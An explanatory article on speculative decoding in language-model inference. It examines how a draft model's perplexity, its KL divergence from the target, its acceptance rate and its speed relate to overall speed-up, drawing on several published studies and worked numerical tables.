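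Real systems deviate slightly because of rounding. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that turning on speculative decoding changed the average length of a model's answers. But with speculative decoding off, the average length also changed with the number of requests processed together, and neither change was consistently in one direction.

### What the draft has to match

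Adding up the chance of acceptance over all tokens gives the acceptance rate at one position:

$$\alpha = \sum_x \min\big(p(x), q(x)\big)$$

This is the overlap between the two distributions. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no token in common.

Perplexity measures how well the draft predicts a text, without using the target's probabilities. Suppose only two tokens are possible. People use the first 80% of the time, but the target gives it a probability of 60%. A draft that matches people has a perplexity of 1.65 on human text, and the target accepts 80% of its tokens. A draft that matches the target has a worse perplexity, 1.81, but the target accepts all its tokens.

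Scoring the draft on text written by the target removes this mismatch. Drafts then differ in loss only by their KL divergence from the target, the quantity that developers also use to check compressed copies. But even this score can put two drafts in the wrong order:

| | Target | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of token 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Probability of token 2 | 0.49 | 0.4999 | 0.39 |
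| Probability of token 3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence from the target (nats) | | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Perplexity on the target's text | | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| Acceptance rate | | 99% | 90% |

Draft A gives token 3 a hundredth of the probability it should have. This raises the draft's perplexity a good deal but lowers acceptance by only about 1 percentage point, because token 3 has a low probability under the target model. Draft B proposes token 1 too often, which lowers acceptance by ten times as much.

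A small KL divergence does guarantee a high acceptance rate. *The Disparate Impacts of Speculative Decoding* (Sandler, Üstün and colleagues, 2025) uses the inequality $\alpha \ge 1 - \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$ to derive a minimum speed-up. A divergence of 0.02 nats guarantees an acceptance rate of at least 90%, and draft B is close to that worst case. The paper also gives a version that uses cross-entropy instead of the divergence, but it guarantees nothing at 2 nats or above. Cross-entropy includes the target's own uncertainty, which doesn't reduce acceptance.

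The acceptance rule is simpler under greedy decoding, where the target model always outputs its most probable token. The system then accepts a drafted token only if it matches that token. If the draft model also decodes greedily, sharpening or flattening its probabilities changes its perplexity but not its acceptance rate, much as temperature hardly affected the speech recogniser's transcripts.

### From acceptance to speed

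Suppose the target accepts each token with the same probability $a$, independently of the others. The second drafted token counts only if the first one survives, the third only if both do, and so on, so a round produces $1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^g$ tokens on average. If a pass of the target takes one unit of time and a pass of the draft takes $c$ units, the round takes $gc + 1$ units. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias combined the two in 2023 into a formula that many later studies use:

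$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1-a^{g+1}}{(1-a)(gc+1)}$$

With four drafted tokens per round, a better draft can easily lose to a faster one:

| | Faster draft | Better draft |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate $a$ | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Relative cost $c$ | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Tokens per round | 3.36 | 3.71 |
| Time per round | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| Speed-up | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The better draft model would need an acceptance rate of about 95% to match the faster one's speed-up. When each uses its best number of drafted tokens, the faster model still gives the larger speed-up, 3.1 with eight tokens compared with 2.4 with six for the better model.

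Liu, Yu and colleagues found a similar case in vLLM, a program that companies use to serve models to many users. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3 70B accepted 75% of the tokens from a 1-billion-parameter draft model, and Qwen3-8B accepted 81% from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Qwen3-8B still sped up much less. Each pass of its draft model took an estimated 37.5% as long as a pass of the target model, compared with 12.5% for the Llama pair. With three drafted tokens per round, the formula gives Qwen3-8B a maximum speed-up of 1.9 times, even if it accepts every token.

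The formula assumes that checking several tokens takes no longer than generating one, which stops being true when a server handles many requests at once and has little spare arithmetic capacity. For Llama 3.1 8B with EAGLE, a small drafting network attached to the target, the speed-up on the same mathematics problems fell from 1.73× to 1.21× as the number of simultaneous requests rose from 1 to 128. Liu, Yu and colleagues also tried drafting a tree of alternative continuations, with 21 tokens to check per round instead of 3. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the average number of tokens produced per round from 2.25 to 2.92. The speed-up improved from 1.65× to 1.85× with one request at a time, but with 64 requests the tree made generation slower than using no draft.

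A draft can also save time by proposing all its tokens at once. *DFlash* (2026) describes a draft of this kind and writes the time per token as

$$\text{time per token} = \frac{T_{\text{draft}} + T_{\text{verify}}}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the average number of tokens a round produces. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Directly Maximizing On-Policy Expected Accepted Length for Speculative Decoding*, compared this design with EAGLE-3, which drafts one token at a time. With greedy decoding on Qwen3-8B, the target accepted an average of 5.67 tokens per round from DFlash and 5.20 from EAGLE-3. That is a difference of 9%, but DFlash gave a speed-up of 4.18 and EAGLE-3 only 1.78.

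### More accurate drafts, slower generation

*Decoding Speculative Decoding* (Yan, Agarwal and Venkataraman, 2024) found that a draft model's accuracy on HellaSwag had little relation to how many of its tokens the target model accepted. The paper reports more than 350 experiments, mostly with LLaMA-65B and OPT-66B as targets and drafts between 5 and 528 times smaller. Its explanation is that most tokens in a sentence are not content words and don't affect whether an answer is right. We can infer little about perplexity from this result about task accuracy, because perplexity does depend on those other tokens.

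Within the OPT family, larger draft models got more tokens accepted, but generation slowed overall as they grew. The time a draft model needed per token rose from 6.2 milliseconds with 125 million parameters to 18.6 milliseconds with 6.7 billion. This time depended mainly on the number of layers, because a model has to compute its layers one after another. OPT-350M took about as long as OPT-1.3B, which has almost four times as many parameters.

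Yan and colleagues used this to design faster draft models. They cut LLaMA-7B down to two drafts of about 1.3 billion parameters each, one with 24 layers and one with 12 wider layers. The target model accepted 3% more tokens from the deeper draft, but the wider one took 49% less time to draft, and overall generation was 41% faster with it.

*BASS* gives the clearest example of a more accurate draft slowing generation. The researchers trained three drafts on the same data for a code model with 7.8 billion parameters and tested them on HumanEval:

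| | Draft with 310M parameters | Draft with 510M parameters | Draft with 1B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Problems the draft solves alone | 5.1% | 11.4% | 5.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 87.4% | 88.5% | 87.2% |
| Time per drafted token | 1.9 ms | 2.6 ms | 2.5 ms |
| Overall time per token | 3.7 ms | 4.5 ms | 4.5 ms |

The 510-million-parameter draft model solved more than twice as many problems as the smallest one, but its acceptance rate was only 1.1 points higher, and generation with it took 22% longer.

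How much a draft model's speed matters depends on the system. Yan and colleagues identified it as the main bottleneck, but they processed one request at a time and drafted six to eight tokens per round. Liu, Yu and colleagues drafted three tokens per round and found that the target model's checking usually took most of the time. For Llama 3 70B, drafting took 21% of the time with one request and 3% with 512. With 512 requests, the time spent checking tokens that the target then rejects matters more than the time spent drafting them.

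The fastest draft method can be a simple text search instead of a language model. The search looks through the prompt and the answer so far for the last few words, then proposes whatever followed them before. It gives a single continuation all the probability, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite. But it takes less than 2% of the running time, and when a model edits code, much of the output repeats the prompt. For the requests with the most repetition, Liu, Yu and colleagues found this method up to 53% faster than EAGLE and EAGLE-3 with three drafted tokens, and up to twice as fast with five.

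### Draft perplexity against acceptance

Bozorgkhoo and Molybog (2026), in *Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)*, measured draft perplexity and acceptance together. They paired ten drafts from the OPT and Qwen families, with 125 million to 4 billion parameters, with 13 targets of 13 to 110 billion, and computed both measures on HellaSwag. Acceptance rose as draft perplexity fell, and they summarise the relation as a plane:

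$$\alpha \approx A \cdot \text{PPL}_{\text{draft}} + B \cdot \text{PPL}_{\text{target}} + C$$

The target's own perplexity had only a weak and inconsistent effect.

The published figures allow a more direct test. For each target model, the ten drafts make 45 pairs, for a total of 585 across all targets. The draft with the lower perplexity had the higher acceptance rate in 549 of them (94%). Perplexity predicted acceptance rate well here, partly because the drafts varied widely in size.

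A quarter of the exceptions involve a single target, OPT-13B, and they show what perplexity leaves out:

| Draft | Perplexity | Acceptance by OPT-13B | Acceptance by Qwen1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.6 | 67.3% | 73.2% |
| OPT-2.7B | 17.4 | 67.9% | 67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 17.9 | 65.2% | 69.0% |
| OPT-1.3B | 19.4 | 66.9% | 65.7% |

OPT-13B accepted slightly more tokens from OPT-2.7B than from Qwen2.5-3B, although the Qwen draft had a much lower perplexity. Qwen1.5-14B accepted considerably more tokens from the Qwen draft. Models from one family probably make similar predictions because they were trained on similar data, and perplexity on a fixed text doesn't measure that similarity. The two families also have different tokenisers, so their perplexities aren't strictly comparable, and Bozorgkhoo and Molybog had to retokenise the targets' output with each draft's tokeniser to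 measure acceptance.

Sandler and colleagues prove a result that helps explain why a draft model's perplexity predicts its acceptance rate as well as it does. They measure each model's distance from the true distribution of the text by the share of probability it misplaces, $r_p$ for the target and $r_q$ for the draft. The acceptance rate is within $r_p$ of $1 - r_q$, the draft's overlap with the true distribution. When the target is close to the true distribution, a draft that matches the text well therefore also matches the target well. If the target misplaces 5% of its probability, for example, the acceptance rate is within 5 percentage points of the draft's overlap.

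The relation between a draft model's perplexity and its acceptance rate can still change with the text. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog found that OPT-350M had a lower perplexity than OPT-125M (25.3 against 29.8) and a higher acceptance rate with OPT-13B (62.8% against 59.6%). *BASS* tested the same two drafts with the same target on summaries of news articles, and OPT-350M had the lower acceptance rate (76.3% against 78.5%). OPT-350M also took more than twice as long to draft each token, so generation took 14.2 milliseconds per token with it, against 8.5 with OPT-125M.

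Bozorgkhoo and Molybog also predict speed, by combining their fitted plane with a formula for how perplexity falls as models grow. They conclude that the best draft is about 200 times smaller than its target, but their own fitted ratio for very large targets, 0.0027, would make it about 370 times smaller. A larger problem is that they estimate time from the number of arithmetic operations, so they assume that a draft with 1% of the target's parameters takes 1% as long per token. In the *BASS* measurements, OPT-125M took 18% as long per token as OPT-13B, despite having about 1% of its parameters. Bozorgkhoo and Molybog did time generation with OPT-13B as the target and judged the results consistent with their predictions. No published study seems to have compared draft perplexity with measured speed across many drafts and targets.

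### The same draft on different tasks

A draft model's speed-up can vary widely between tasks, so no single figure describes it well. With greedy decoding on Qwen3-8B, the best draft model that Zhang and colleagues trained made generation 6.82 times as fast on competition mathematics and 3.08 times as fast on conversation.

Sandler and colleagues gave school mathematics problems in several languages to a Qwen2.5 target with 3 billion parameters and a draft with 0.5 billion. The average acceptance rate differed by 13% between the fastest and slowest languages. Japanese had the lowest accuracy and the smallest speed-up. Across individual problems, how closely the draft fit the text had a rank correlation of 0.44 with acceptance, so it helps explain which requests run slowly but predicts the speed of any single request poorly.

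They then fine-tuned drafts with extra weight on the languages where the cross-entropy between target and draft was highest. This improved their measure of unfairness by 12% on average. The measure is based on how much cross-entropy varies between languages, not how much speed varies, and part of that variation may come from the target's own uncertainty.

### Training drafts for acceptance

If the draft only has to match the target, developers can train it to do that directly. In *Online Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024) kept training the draft while the system was in use. When the target rejects a token, it has already computed the probabilities the draft should have given, so getting these corrections takes no extra computation. Training on them raised the acceptance rate by 0.1 to 0.65 and made responses 1.42 to 2.17 times as fast.

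That method minimises a divergence such as KL. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding*, argue that this is the wrong goal for a small model. A perfect draft would have the lowest divergence and the highest acceptance, but a draft is too small to match the target everywhere, and the best compromise for one goal may not be the best for the other. They instead maximise the expected accepted length, the average number of drafted tokens that survive in a round:

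$$\mathbb{E}[\text{accepted length}] = a_1 + a_1 a_2 + \dots + a_1 a_2 \cdots a_g$$

where $a_j$ is the chance that the target accepts the $j$th token if it accepted all the earlier ones. For sampling, $a_j$ is the overlap of the two distributions. For greedy decoding, it is the draft's probability for the target's top choice. In their tests, training with the version that suited the decoding method gave longer accepted runs than KL training.

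Early tokens matter most in this formula. With three drafted tokens and acceptance rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, the expected accepted length is 2.1. Reversing the order lowers it to 1.4, although the average rate is the same. Perplexity, like the average rate, gives every position equal weight.

Zhang and colleagues train the draft model on drafts it writes itself, because those are what the target model will have to check. With greedy decoding on Qwen3-8B, their method raised DFlash's average speed-up from 4.18 to 5.09. The best competing method, which minimises KL divergences with fixed weights for each position, reached 4.75. In tests of Qwen3-4B on conversations, keeping KL but weighting each token by its effect on the rest of the round raised the accepted length from 5.27 tokens to 5.33. Replacing KL with the overlap raised it further, to 5.45, but made no real difference when the weights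 were fixed (5.26 tokens against 5.27).

They also measured how well four quantities predict speed-up. They used one target, Qwen3-4B, and one draft, and calculated rank correlations over the individual requests in seven benchmarks:

| Measure | All requests | Range over the seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Average acceptance rate over all drafted positions | 0.69 | 0.60–0.74 |
| Expected reachable length | 0.81 | 0.74–0.86 |
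| Expected accepted length | 0.96 | 0.93–0.97 |
| Actual accepted length | 0.98 | 0.95–0.99 |

The average acceptance rate does worst because it includes positions after the first rejection, which the system discards. The comparison does not include perplexity. The most similar measure it includes is the expected reachable length, the number of tokens of the target's text that the draft is expected to reproduce before its first deviation. This also uses only the draft's probabilities for a given text, but it can be higher for an overconfident draft. In an example from the paper, the target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A draft that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a longer reachable length over two positions than a perfect copy of the target (0.92 against 0.79), but the target accepts an average of only 1.19 of its tokens, against 2 for the copy. The draft's perplexity on the target's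 text would be worse than the copy's (2.68 against 1.96), so choosing by perplexity would give the right draft here.

The correlations of 0.96 and 0.98 come from comparing different requests handled by one draft model, whose time per round hardly varies. They don't show that a developer can use accepted length to choose between drafts of different designs. EAGLE-3 and DFlash differed by 9% in accepted length but by more than a factor of two in speed, so a developer choosing between such drafts has to time them on the hardware they will run on, with the kind of requests they will serve.
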